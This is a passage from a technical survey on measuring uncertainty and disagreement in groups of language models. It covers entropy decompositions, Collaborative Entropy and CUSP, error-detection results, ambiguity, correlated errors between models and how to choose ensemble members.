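Each loss function has its own version of the identity, with its own total. In the running example, disagreement makes up 35% of the total for log loss, 42% for the Brier score and 59% for zero–one loss. A statement such as "a third of the group's uncertainty comes from disagreement" is therefore meaningless unless the loss function is specified.

Disagreement can also be measured around the logarithmic pool instead of the linear one. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the resulting average of KL(pool‖member) the spread. In the example it is 0.85 bits, which is also the constant amount by which the logarithmic pool's loss is lower than its members' average loss. The spread is lower than the reverse mutual information of 0.96 bits because the logarithmic pool is the distribution that minimises this average.

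### Bounds, normalization and small groups

The between-model part measures how much information an answer gives about which member produced it, so it can't exceed the entropy of the members' weights. For S equally weighted members, this limit is log₂ S, or 1.58 bits for three. For weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it is only 0.92 bits. The between-model part also can't exceed log₂ J, the maximum entropy for J answers. Three equally weighted members reach 1.58 bits only if no two of them give any probability to the same answer.

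Yu and colleagues divide the between-model part by log₂ of the smaller of S and J, so that it ranges from 0 to 1. In the running example, this gives 0.46/1.58 = 0.29. They divide the group entropy by log₂ J, so when there are more answers than members, the divisors differ and the normalized scores no longer satisfy the identity.

Stray answers can lower the normalized group entropy without lowering the normalized disagreement. If two members are each certain of a different answer, both normalized scores are 1. If each member also produces one stray answer in ten draws, and the two stray answers differ, the normalized disagreement stays at 1 while the normalized group entropy drops to 0.73. Yu and colleagues warn that a group may pass a threshold for total uncertainty while its members favour different answers, though they have not measured how often this happens. The normalized disagreement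 can exceed the normalized group entropy only when there are more answers than members.

When the models in a group represent a wider population, a small group tends to understate the population's disagreement, because the group's average is always closer to its own members than the population's average would be. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) separates disagreement among the actual members from disagreement across the distribution they come from.

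Multiplying the variance of probabilities by S/(S − 1) corrects it, as in the usual formula for a sample variance. The same factor corrects the average pairwise divergence. The figure of 1.42 bits averages over all nine ordered pairs in a group of three, including the three that compare a model with itself and so have zero divergence. Leaving those out gives 2.13 bits, which is 3/2 times as much.

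For the between-model part, the factor is only an approximation that works when the members' distributions are close together, because the divergence then behaves like a weighted variance. It would raise the example's 0.46 bits to 0.69. The approximation can fail badly when models differ a lot. For example, if every model in a population is certain of one of 100 equally common answers, the true value is 6.64 bits, but groups of three would average about 1.57 bits, and the factor would raise that only to 2.35.

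All these corrections assume that the members are independent draws from one population. That is reasonable for training runs that differ only in their random seed, but hard to defend for a mixed group, because nobody sampled its members from a population. The 0.46 bits needs no correction for group size if it is only meant to measure how much these three models disagree.

If the same number of members answers every question, the factor is constant and doesn't change how the questions rank by disagreement. It does affect comparisons between groups of different sizes. It also magnifies the false disagreement that comes from estimating each member's probabilities from a few draws.

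### Collaborative Entropy

Sun and colleagues proposed Collaborative Entropy (CoE) in March 2026 as a measure for groups of different language models. For K members it is

CoE = (1/K) Σ H(p_m) + Σ w_m KL(p_m‖p_lin).

With equal weights, this is the right-hand side of the entropy identity, so CoE equals the entropy of the linear pool, which is 1.32 bits in the running example. Sun and colleagues correctly stress that CoE is not an ensemble predictor, but its value depends only on the averaged distribution.

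With unequal weights, the formula no longer matches the identity, because it weights each entropy by 1/K but each divergence by w_m. If the weights are 1, 0 and 0, the pool is just model 1, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. CoE is 0.86 bits, the average entropy of all three models, even though two of them have no influence on the pool. Using w_m in both sums would restore the identity.

Sun and colleagues prove that CoE is never negative, that it is zero only if every member is certain of the same answer, and that when all members are certain, the within-model part is zero but any disagreement remains. With equal weights, the first two properties follow from CoE being an entropy. If each model in the running example put all its probability on its favourite answer, without gaining any knowledge, the within-model part would fall from 0.86 bits to zero and the between-model part would rise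 from 0.46 to 0.92. The total would then be the entropy of the votes.

Sun and colleagues also claim that the KL divergence works better than the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) because it is asymmetric and measures each member's departure from the consensus. But the weighted average of KL divergences from the linear pool is the generalized JSD, and with equal weights, swapping any two members doesn't change it. Their "Jensen–Shannon" version appears to apply the two-distribution formula to each member and the pool, then average the results. That gives 0.13 bits for the running example instead of 0.46, so they are comparing two different uses of the same divergence.

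They support the claim with a procedure meant to improve the group's answers by lowering CoE. On 200 trivia questions with a Llama and a Qwen model, they report an accuracy gain of 39.0% with the KL divergence and 27.5% with their Jensen–Shannon version. The procedure as printed cannot produce this difference. It first assigns probability 1 to each model's most likely answer, then multiplies each model's weight by one minus its entropy. Every entropy is zero by then, so the weights stay equal, as they started. With either divergence, the procedure is therefore an equal-weight vote, in which any disagreement between two models is a tie.

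Other figures in the work are also hard to reconcile. For the same pair of models and the same questions, the group's accuracy is 65% to 70% in one experiment and 92% to 95% in another. Sun and colleagues also state that the average entropy of the members equals the within-model part, but with three models they report an AUROC of 0.687 for the first and 0.673 for the second. The claimed advantage of the KL divergence depends on these experiments, though the identity does not.

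### CUSP

CUSP, which Yu and colleagues published in September 2026, uses the same mathematics but reports total uncertainty and disagreement as separate scores. It averages the models' answer frequencies in an equal-weight linear pool and takes the most probable class as the group's answer. The "collective uncertainty" is the normalized entropy of the pool, and the conflict score is the normalized JSD.

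CUSP needs no token probabilities, so it works with commercial models, but CoE's definition uses the length-adjusted probabilities of the generated texts. Yu and colleagues also state the identity explicitly and credit the generalized JSD to a 1991 paper by Lin.

One reason Yu and colleagues give for equal weights is that they allow an exact split, but any fixed weights do so if both parts use them. They also tested a variant that weights each model by the inverse of its entropy. In the running example, this would raise model 3's weight to 0.48 and make B the group's answer. The total would still be 1.32 bits, with 0.79 within models and 0.54 between them (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Neither weighting was better in all of their tests. Their stronger argument for equal weights is that a model can have low entropy and still be wrong, so inverse-entropy weights can give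 a confident but wrong model too much influence.

To check that the JSD measures conflict, Yu and colleagues labelled a question as conflicted if at least one of three or more models, or one of a pair, favoured a different class from the rest. They then calculated how well each score separated conflicted questions from the others:

| Models | Collective uncertainty | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 0.872 | 0.916 |
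| Large open models | 0.962 | 0.982 |
| Commercial models | 0.879 | 0.874 |

These AUROCs measure how well each score detects conflict between models, not wrong answers. High values are unsurprising because the labels and scores come from the same sampled distributions. Collective uncertainty does nearly as well as the JSD, and slightly better for commercial models, partly because it includes the JSD. The JSD can't match the labels perfectly because it also increases when models favour the same answer with different confidence.

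## When disagreement points to errors, and what else causes it

A score that detects conflict between models helps catch wrong answers only if the models conflict more on the questions they get wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues have the strongest evidence that they do. Other researchers found a much smaller benefit, partly because they measured something different.

### A measure that needs only text

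Hamidieh and colleagues measure the uncertainty of one model at a time, the reference model, and use the other models for comparison. They need neither token probabilities nor a common candidate set, so their method also works for translations and summaries. A sentence encoder turns each response into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors serves as the similarity of the two responses. The measure has two parts and a total:

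within-model part = 1 − average similarity among the reference model's own responses

total = 1 − average similarity between the reference model's responses and those of all members

disagreement = total − within-model part

If the reference model gives the same wrong answer every time, the within-model part of its uncertainty is zero, but the total still rises if the other models answer differently.

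The running example shows how this relates to the split of the group entropy. Let the similarity be 1 for two responses that give the same answer and 0 otherwise, and count the reference model as one of the members:

| Reference model | Within-model part | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.335 | 0.196 | 0.531 |
| Model 2 | 0.460 | 0.097 | 0.557 |
| Model 3 | 0.198 | 0.421 | 0.619 |

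Model 3 gives the most consistent answers but has the highest total, because the other models rarely give its most common answer. The disagreement column averages 0.238, which equals the variance of the members' probabilities from the previous section. In this simplified case, the method therefore computes the Brier-score version of disagreement separately for each member.

Disagreement cannot exceed the reference model's similarity to itself, as long as no similarity is negative. A model that gives ten unrelated answers is probably wrong, but its similarity to itself is low, so its disagreement must be low too.

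### Results on ten tasks

Hamidieh and colleagues gave their five models 100 prompts from each of ten tasks. To keep the number of responses equal, they compared ten samples from the reference model alone with two samples from each of the five models. Llama 3 70B judged whether the reference model's first response was right. These are the AUROCs for detecting errors, averaged over the five reference models:

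| Task | Within-model part | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WMT16 (German-to-English translation) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| NQ-open (real search queries) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
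| AmbigQA (open questions, some of them ambiguous) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Adding disagreement raised the average on every task, even though disagreement alone was barely better than chance on six of them. The limit on disagreement helps explain this. When the reference model is uncertain about an answer, the answer is often wrong but cannot have high disagreement, which lowers the AUROC of disagreement alone. The total avoids this problem because it also includes the reference model's own uncertainty.

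The three largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on WMT16. The HotpotQA gain is the most convincing, since every model made at least 29 errors there and gained between 0.10 and 0.20. On CoQA and WMT16, each model made only three to nine errors. With five errors among 100 answers, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.12, nearly as large as either gain.

Disagreement was most useful where a model seemed most certain. Hamidieh and colleagues pooled the responses from all the tasks and divided them into thirds by the within-model part. In the most self-consistent third, wrong answers had higher disagreement than right ones, and the gap narrowed in the other two. The gap was also significant among the 5% of responses with the lowest within-model part. Some earlier methods use a second model only when the first one's answers vary, so they skip the cases where a second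 model would help most.

Taking more samples from one model did not match sampling several models. On TriviaQA, twenty samples from the reference model reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.84, depending on the model, while a single sample from each of the five models reached 0.84 to 0.93. The size of the gain is less clear. With ten responses on each side, it averages 0.12 in this comparison, but only 0.04 in the main results for the same task and models. It also depends on how responses are compared, rising from 0.04 to 0.09 on TriviaQA when an NLI model replaced the sentence encoder.

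As in the tests by Tan and colleagues, the sampling settings may have made the single models look more certain than they were. Hamidieh and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. With these settings, a model choosing between two one-token answers never produces the less likely one unless it assigns that answer a probability above about 18%.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, adding disagreement raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are long out of date, and an AUROC of 0.58 is of little practical use, but adding disagreement also raised the AUROC for the small models.

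The gains in AUROC did not always lead to higher accuracy when the software refused to answer the most uncertain fifth of the questions. On HotpotQA, accuracy on the remaining questions was 69.2% when the software used total uncertainty to choose which questions to refuse, and 66.2% when it used only the within-model part. On TruthfulQA, total uncertainty did worse, with 73.0% against 75.0%.

### A smaller gain in another mixed group

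Vashurin and colleagues tested disagreement in a mixed group of four models: Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma 4 E4B, Phi-4-multimodal and MiniCPM-o 4.5. All four scored the same candidate answers to each question, which was given in its original wording without clarifications. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged the answer with the highest average probability. The questions were 1,000 from CoQAR-U, about passages that the models could read, and the 830 unambiguous questions in AmbigQA, which the models had to answer from memory.

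For comparison, Vashurin and colleagues also fine-tuned several copies of Gemma 4 E4B that differed only in the order of their training examples. The AUROCs for detecting errors in the group's answer were:

| Group | Questions | Accuracy | Within-model part | Between-model part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | CoQAR-U | 92% | 0.744 | 0.721 | 0.752 |
| Mixed | AmbigQA | 36% | 0.751 | 0.578 | 0.769 |
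| Copies | CoQAR-U | 92% | 0.780 | 0.533 | 0.781 |
| Copies | AmbigQA | 29% | 0.836 | 0.697 | 0.836 |

Adding disagreement to the within-model part raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02 in the mixed group and by almost nothing among the copies.

The two studies' results for disagreement alone are closer than they look. Disagreement alone reached 0.72 on CoQAR-U and 0.77 on CoQA, which come from the same conversations. On AmbigQA, it reached 0.58 in one study and 0.52 in the other. Both studies found that the total did better than disagreement alone. They differ in how much disagreement adds, and much of that difference probably comes from the score each study had before adding it.

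Hamidieh and colleagues start from one model's consistency with itself, so everything the other models contribute is new information. Vashurin and colleagues use the average entropy of four models as their within-model part, so that part already includes the other models' uncertainty. In the running example, model 3 has an entropy of 0.55 bits, but the average is 0.86 bits because models 1 and 2 have higher entropies. If model 3 is wrong, the average already gives some warning, even without the disagreement term.

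The two studies also differ in which answer they check for errors, a single model's or the pooled one. Suppose that A is right in the running example. Model 3's answer, B, is then a confident error, and comparing it with the other models helps to expose it. But the linear pool answers A, so the group has made no error. Disagreement is best at catching mistakes that one model makes alone, and pooling already removes many of these.

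Cross-scoring may narrow the gap further, because it picks up alternatives that ten samples miss, which makes the within-model part a stronger baseline. Measuring how much each factor matters would require scoring the same models and questions both ways. Until then, the larger gains are the better guide for checking a single model's answer, and the smaller gains are the better guide for using the pooled answer.

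### Error detection with Collaborative Entropy and CUSP

Sun and colleagues tested Collaborative Entropy on 200 TriviaQA questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and then with Mistral 7B as a third member. Apart from the two parts of their own measure, the baselines were averages of single-model scores: semantic entropy, token-level entropy, and the probability that a model gives to its answer being false. The AUROCs were:

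| Score | Two models | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Average semantic entropy | 0.670 | 0.687 |
| Within-model part | 0.666 | 0.673 |
| Between-model part | 0.661 | 0.716 |
| Collaborative Entropy | 0.683 | 0.772 |

The apparent large gain from adding disagreement in the three-model result is hard to rely on. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 37.5% when Mistral joined, so the two columns concern different sets of errors. Collaborative Entropy also has exactly the same accuracy as its within-model part after discarding the most uncertain 5%, 10% or 20% of answers, which is odd for a score that supposedly ranks errors much better. Sun and colleagues report 43.7% accuracy after discarding 5% of answers, which is impossible because, if 37.5% of all answers are right, discarding 5% can raise accuracy to 39.5% at most.

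Yu and colleagues ran a broader test of CUSP, with 600 questions about images from two benchmarks, ScienceQA and MMMU-Pro. They used eight small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, six large ones with 27 to 35 billion, and six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They formed every possible group of three models within each category. The baselines were the entropy of the votes and the entropy of the group's most certain member.

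Group entropy was the best score for small models (average AUROC 0.764) and large ones (0.906), while disagreement was best for commercial models (0.819). Disagreement might do best there because strong post-trained models seldom vary their answers, which would leave little information in the within-model part, but Yu and colleagues did not test this. They caution that the 20 commercial groups come from only six models, so the result may not hold for others.

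As groups of small models grew from two to eight members, the group entropy detected errors better, but the AUROC of disagreement fell from 0.709 to 0.588. Yu and colleagues consider the fall unsurprising because disagreement measures conflict rather than error. It may have happened because a larger group is more likely to include a model that disagrees with a right answer.

The scores did much worse in a multi-step system, where a text-only model asked three vision models for evidence about an image over three rounds and then answered the question. Yu and colleagues used the highest group entropy from any round as a warning that the final answer might be wrong. It reached an AUROC of 0.619 on 100 questions, about two standard errors above chance. Group entropy cannot detect cases where the evidence is consistent but the model combining it draws the wrong conclusion.

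### Overlapping and complementary skills

Disagreement is a better sign of error when the models can answer the same questions. Hamidieh and colleagues measured this with overlap and complementarity. Overlap is the number of questions that both models in a pair answered correctly divided by the number that at least one did, averaged over all pairs. Complementarity is how much accuracy would rise above the best model's if someone could pick a correct model whenever there was one. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, including 50 that both get right, the overlap is 50/70 = 0.71 and the complementarity is 10 percentage points.

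Across tasks, the AUROC of disagreement alone correlated at +0.72 with overlap and −0.72 with complementarity. Models with different skills disagree more, but their disagreement is a weaker sign of error. When only the reference model can answer a question, the others contradict it with wrong answers, so disagreement is high even though the reference model is right. Models with similar skills agree on questions they can answer and often give different answers to those they can't.

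The correlation is less certain than the explanation. It comes from about ten tasks, so the true value could be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Overlap also depends on how easy a task is. Two models with independent errors have an overlap of 0.90 if both are 95% accurate, but only 0.11 if both are 20% accurate. The tasks with the highest overlap, CoQA and WMT16, are also the ones with very few errors.

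Both quantities are easy to compute on questions with known answers. If complementarity is high, a group of models may still be good at finding answers, but its disagreement needs a separate test before anyone treats it as a sign of error.

### Different answer formats

Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge. Format is the first to rule out because it is the easiest to fix. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their between-model part may pick up differences in length and layout from each developer's post-training.

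Measures that compare whole responses are especially likely to be affected by differences in wording or reasoning that don't change the answer. On GSM8K, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Two solutions that reach 42 by different methods may look less alike than two nearly identical ones that end in 42 and 43. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest varied styles of answering as one reason for the small gain on GSM8K.

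A few dozen easy questions can reveal the problem. If every member answers them correctly, any disagreement the software reports comes from format or mistakes in grouping. Another check is to have one model rewrite all responses in the same format, without changing the answers, and then measure the disagreement again, since real conflict remains after the rewriting. Where short answers exist, it is simpler to extract them before grouping, as Sun and colleagues also propose.

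### Several right answers

Two models asked to name a city in Rwanda can disagree without either being wrong, if one always answers Kigali and the other always answers Butare. Their disagreement is then 1 bit, the maximum for two models. Such cases may be why adding disagreement helped so little on TruthfulQA, where a question can have many acceptable answers.

To check whether different answers are compatible, the software can show each model the other models' answers and ask whether they are also correct. If the models accept one another's answers, they probably have no factual dispute. The software should present the answers as the user's text, because models are more confident in answers that seem to be their own. The check also needs testing on questions with known answers, because a model that accepts every answer would make every conflict look harmless.

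A narrower question, such as "What is the largest city in Rwanda?", often solves the problem. If the user wants several answers, each model can give a full list, and the software can compare the lists item by item. For summaries, comparing individual claims makes more sense than comparing whole texts, because two good summaries may select different facts.

### Ambiguous questions

If a question has two readings, models that have learned the same facts may each answer a different one. In the earlier example, "Who won the race?", suppose that Ada won one race and Ben another. Two models may have learned both results, but if one answers for the first race and the other for the second, both with certainty, they disagree by 1 bit.

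Vashurin and colleagues separate this from missing knowledge by giving every member the same set of clarified questions. Let p_mk be member m's distribution for clarification k. Averaging over the clarifications gives p_m, and averaging p_m over the members gives p. The entropy of p then has three parts:

H(p) = average of H(p_mk) + average of [H(p_m) − average over k of H(p_mk)] + [H(p) − average of H(p_m)].

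The three parts of the total uncertainty are the uncertainty that remains after clarification, the uncertainty that clarification would remove (specification uncertainty), and the disagreement between models. In the example of the two races, both models answer Ada to one clarified question and Ben to the other. Each p_m is therefore an even split between the two names, so the disagreement is zero and the full one bit of uncertainty is specification uncertainty.

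To test this, Vashurin and colleagues deleted the sentences that supported the answer from 1,000 passages and checked which scores could tell the damaged passages from the intact ones. They also tried to separate 1,141 ambiguous AmbigQA questions from the 830 unambiguous ones. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications per input. The AUROCs for the mixed group were:

| Score | Damaged passages | Ambiguous questions |
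|---|---|---|
| Specification uncertainty | 0.787 | 0.602 |
| Disagreement without clarifications | 0.711 | 0.454 |
| Disagreement with clarifications | 0.523 | 0.440 |
| Group entropy without clarifications | 0.780 | 0.500 |

Ordinary disagreement rose noticeably on damaged passages, apparently because the models filled the gap in different ways. Once the models shared the same clarifications, their disagreement was nearly useless for detecting damage. The group entropy detected damage almost as well as the specification term, but it could not show that missing information was the cause. Ambiguous questions were much harder to detect, and the score of 0.602 is only a modest success.

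A single model is enough to detect missing information. Each of the four models, using only its own answers to the clarified inputs, reached 0.77 or 0.78 on the damaged passages.

GPT-5.6 Luna's clarifications may have added facts that helped the models answer, as well as removing ambiguity. They raised the mixed group's accuracy from 31.7% to 39.5% on ambiguous questions, but also from 36.3% to 42.5% on unambiguous ones. If the clarifications did add facts, the method counts some of the models' lack of knowledge as ambiguity.

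Ambiguity is the likely cause when disagreement falls sharply after every member receives the same clarified question. The remedy is to ask the user what they meant. Guessing is a poor substitute. On the damaged passages, the invented additions raised accuracy from 36.4% to 47.2%, while accuracy on the intact passages was 92.0%.

### Members of unequal skill

A weak model can cause disagreement on questions that the others answer easily, but disagreement can also be a poor sign of error when a strong model is grouped with weaker ones. On GSM8K, Llama was right 69% of the time, Gemma 39% and Mistral 35%. With Llama as the reference model, disagreement alone had an AUROC of 0.346, well below chance, so Llama's right answers tended to have more disagreement than its wrong ones. Adding disagreement lowered the AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. On XSum, Qwen was right 48% of the time and the others at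 most 20%, and disagreement alone had an AUROC of 0.31. Adding disagreement lowered the AUROC only slightly there, from 0.819 to 0.811.

Hamidieh and colleagues chose models of similar size to avoid such imbalances, but the models still differed in accuracy on these two tasks.

Each model's average divergence from the linear pool shows which one differs most from the group. Divergence alone cannot show whether that model is the least accurate or the only one reliable on the subject, so the models also need to be tested on questions with known answers, scored separately for each subject. If the most divergent model is also the least accurate, the pool can exclude it for that subject or give it a lower weight. If it is the most accurate, the consistency of its own answers may be a better guide to its errors than its disagreement with the other models.

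## Errors that models share, and how to choose the models

When all the models in a group make the same mistake, comparing their answers cannot reveal it. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence that an answer is correct when the models rarely make the same mistakes.

### How often wrong answers coincide

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They left out questions that either model got right, because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right.

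| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Random choice among wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The last column is calculated as if all wrong options were equally tempting. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of errors and the other two attract 15% each, two unrelated models that both err will agree 54% of the time. Much of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. Shared errors mislead a user in either case, but the cause matters when choosing models, because replacing one model with another doesn't make a wrong option less tempting.

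*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a stricter baseline. For each pair among 38 models, it estimates from the other 36 how often wrong answers to the same question coincide. Shared failure still exceeded this baseline on average across ten benchmarks. Some of the excess may come from questions that are hard for every model, because the baseline uses each model's overall error rate.

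In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the difficulty of the items explains little of the correlation between models' errors. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, the correlation dropped to 0.06.

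All nine models gave the same label on 319 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous labels were wrong. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since the sample deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Even so, the group's vote was right on 72.0% of the items, while the vote in Kohli's simulation of independent models with the same error patterns was right on about 94%.

Newer models also share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions. It reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, but it doesn't give the rate expected by chance. If the figure is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, picking wrong options at random would give 67% when two models fail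 and 100% when only one does.

The vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of these questions, less than the best model's 90.5%. If the models had been equally accurate but made independent errors, the vote would have been right on about 98%, so shared errors lowered its accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

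*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of different models' forecasts, defining a model's error as its probability for "yes" minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. On 568 resolved questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77. Excluding 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average.

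Spiro contrasts this correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that the three models act almost as a single forecaster. But part of the 0.77 reflects events that no forecaster could have predicted, rather than ignorance that the models share, because every error depends on the outcome as well as the forecast. For example, two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, even if they have nothing else in common.

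### Which models fail together

More accurate models tend to make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data predicted that two models of average accuracy would choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions that both answered wrongly. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rose to 74%. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face data, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company added 7 and a shared architecture added 8.

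Flawed answer keys may explain some of the effect. If the key is wrong, two good models that both give the true answer will seem to make the same error. Such questions also make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors, because it makes fewer real ones.

Models from the same developer don't always make more similar errors than models from different developers. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, also found no clear sign that models from the same family had more similar errors. On medical questions, however, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, estimated correlations of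 0.7 to 0.8 within families and 0.4 to 0.5 between them. Measuring the similarity on the task at hand is therefore safer than inferring it from the developer.

Measuring shared errors requires questions with known answers, so Tieman and Markou looked for a way to predict them from ordinary text. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared the models in three steps:

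1. Compress two models' responses separately and then joined together. If joining them saves a lot of space, the texts share many patterns and the distance between the models is small.
2. Repeat the comparison after shuffling the bytes of every response, which keeps the frequency of each byte but destroys the order.
3. Remove the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts predict. The remainder reflects how the models arrange their text.

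Pairs of models with a larger remaining distance had less shared failure on all ten benchmarks. The average rank correlation was −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning. Difference in meaning by itself had almost no correlation with shared failure (−0.02). Shared failure was 0.167 in the fifth of pairs with the smallest remaining distance and 0.086 in the fifth with the largest, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

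A correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks. The distance may help shortlist models when no labelled questions are available, but it can't establish that a given pair is independent. Tieman and Markou did not test whether groups chosen this way perform better.

### The effective number of members

Suppose that M members estimate a number, their errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of r. The error of their average then has the variance

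σ² (1 + (M − 1)r) / M.

For independent members it would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent members that would do as well as the actual group:

M_eff = M / (1 + (M − 1)r).

As the group grows, M_eff approaches 1/r, so adding members eventually makes almost no difference.

| Group | M | r | M_eff | Limit 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting models (Spiro) | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
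| Classifiers (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Invented example | 10 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Estimates from different models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Estimates from one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 30 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Spiro puts the effective size of the three forecasting models at 1.3, but that is the limit for infinitely many such models.

The last two rows come from an experiment that matches the formula's setting. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and measured the errors in powers of ten. They split each error into three parts: the model's average error over all questions, its additional average error on the particular question, and the single answer's deviation from the model's average for that question. Averaging repeated answers from one model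 reduces only the last part, which was small. In the median case, the geometric mean of thirty answers from the same model had an error only 1.7% lower than that of a single answer.

The formula has several limits:

- It describes only how much errors vary around their average. If all members tend to overestimate, so does the group. In the main data from Fortuna and Bertalanič, all 15 models overestimated on average, so averaging them did not shrink this bias at all.
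- It assumes equally good members. If two members have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 4, their average has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the better member alone.
- It assumes equal weights. If two members are identical and a third is independent, the average correlation is 1/3 and M_eff is 1.8. Giving the third member half of the total weight raises it to 2.
- It doesn't predict the accuracy of a vote. That depends on how errors cluster across three or more members, which pairwise correlations do not determine.
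- The value of r belongs to a set of questions as well as to the models. Adding questions that are very hard for everyone can raise it without any change in the models.

The formula also requires the correlation between errors, not between answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) concludes that five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, because the number of positive votes varied more between packages than it would have if the votes were independent. But five perfect models would also always agree, and this calculation would count them as one independent evaluation.

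### Near-copies

Some pairs of models almost always choose the same wrong option when both err. On Helm, a version of Llama 3.2 that accepts images chose the same wrong option as the text-only Llama 3.1 in 97% of their joint errors, which is unsurprising because the first builds on the second. Kim and colleagues also found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, agreed in 99.87% of their joint errors, differing on roughly four of about 3,000 questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

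Adding a near-copy of a model gives that model's answers more weight in the pool but adds almost no information about the question. In the running example, adding an exact copy of model 3 lowers the linear pool's probability for A from 0.503 to 0.380 and raises its probability for B from 0.413 to 0.533, so the group's answer changes from A to B. The between-model part rises from 0.46 to 0.54 bits. Adding a copy of model 1 instead would raise the probability for A and lower the between-model part to 0.40 bits.

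The simplest remedy is to keep one model from each such pair. If a group has to include both, the two can split the weight of one model. Giving model 3 and its copy one sixth each, and the other two models one third each, exactly restores the original pool and disagreement. Testing models on questions with known answers will reveal near-copies even when their names and developers differ.

### Balancing skill and difference

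Combining models that make different errors helps only if the models are accurate enough. In the experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with repeated answers from one of them. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than repeated answers from its most accurate model.

The fact-checking study also supports choosing models that make different errors. A second stage of checking improved the result by 10.0 points where its errors least resembled those of the model whose verdict it replaced, and by 3.0 points where they were most alike. This comparison covers only six configurations.

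The results of Hamidieh and colleagues on overlapping skills are another reason to prefer models of similar skill when measuring uncertainty. Low error correlation alone is not enough, because a weak model's errors may correlate little with a strong model's simply because the weak model fails on many easy questions.

Turkmen and colleagues balance skill and difference with a single quantity, the mutual information between the members' answers and the truth. Their method applies to true/false questions. Let Y be the right answer, X_j the answer of model j, and X_S the answers of the models already chosen. The selection has three steps:

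1. Start with the model whose answers carry the most information about Y on a set of labelled questions.
2. Add the model with the largest I(Y; X_j | X_S), the information that its answer provides about Y when the answers in X_S are already known.
3. Repeat until the group reaches the size that the budget allows.

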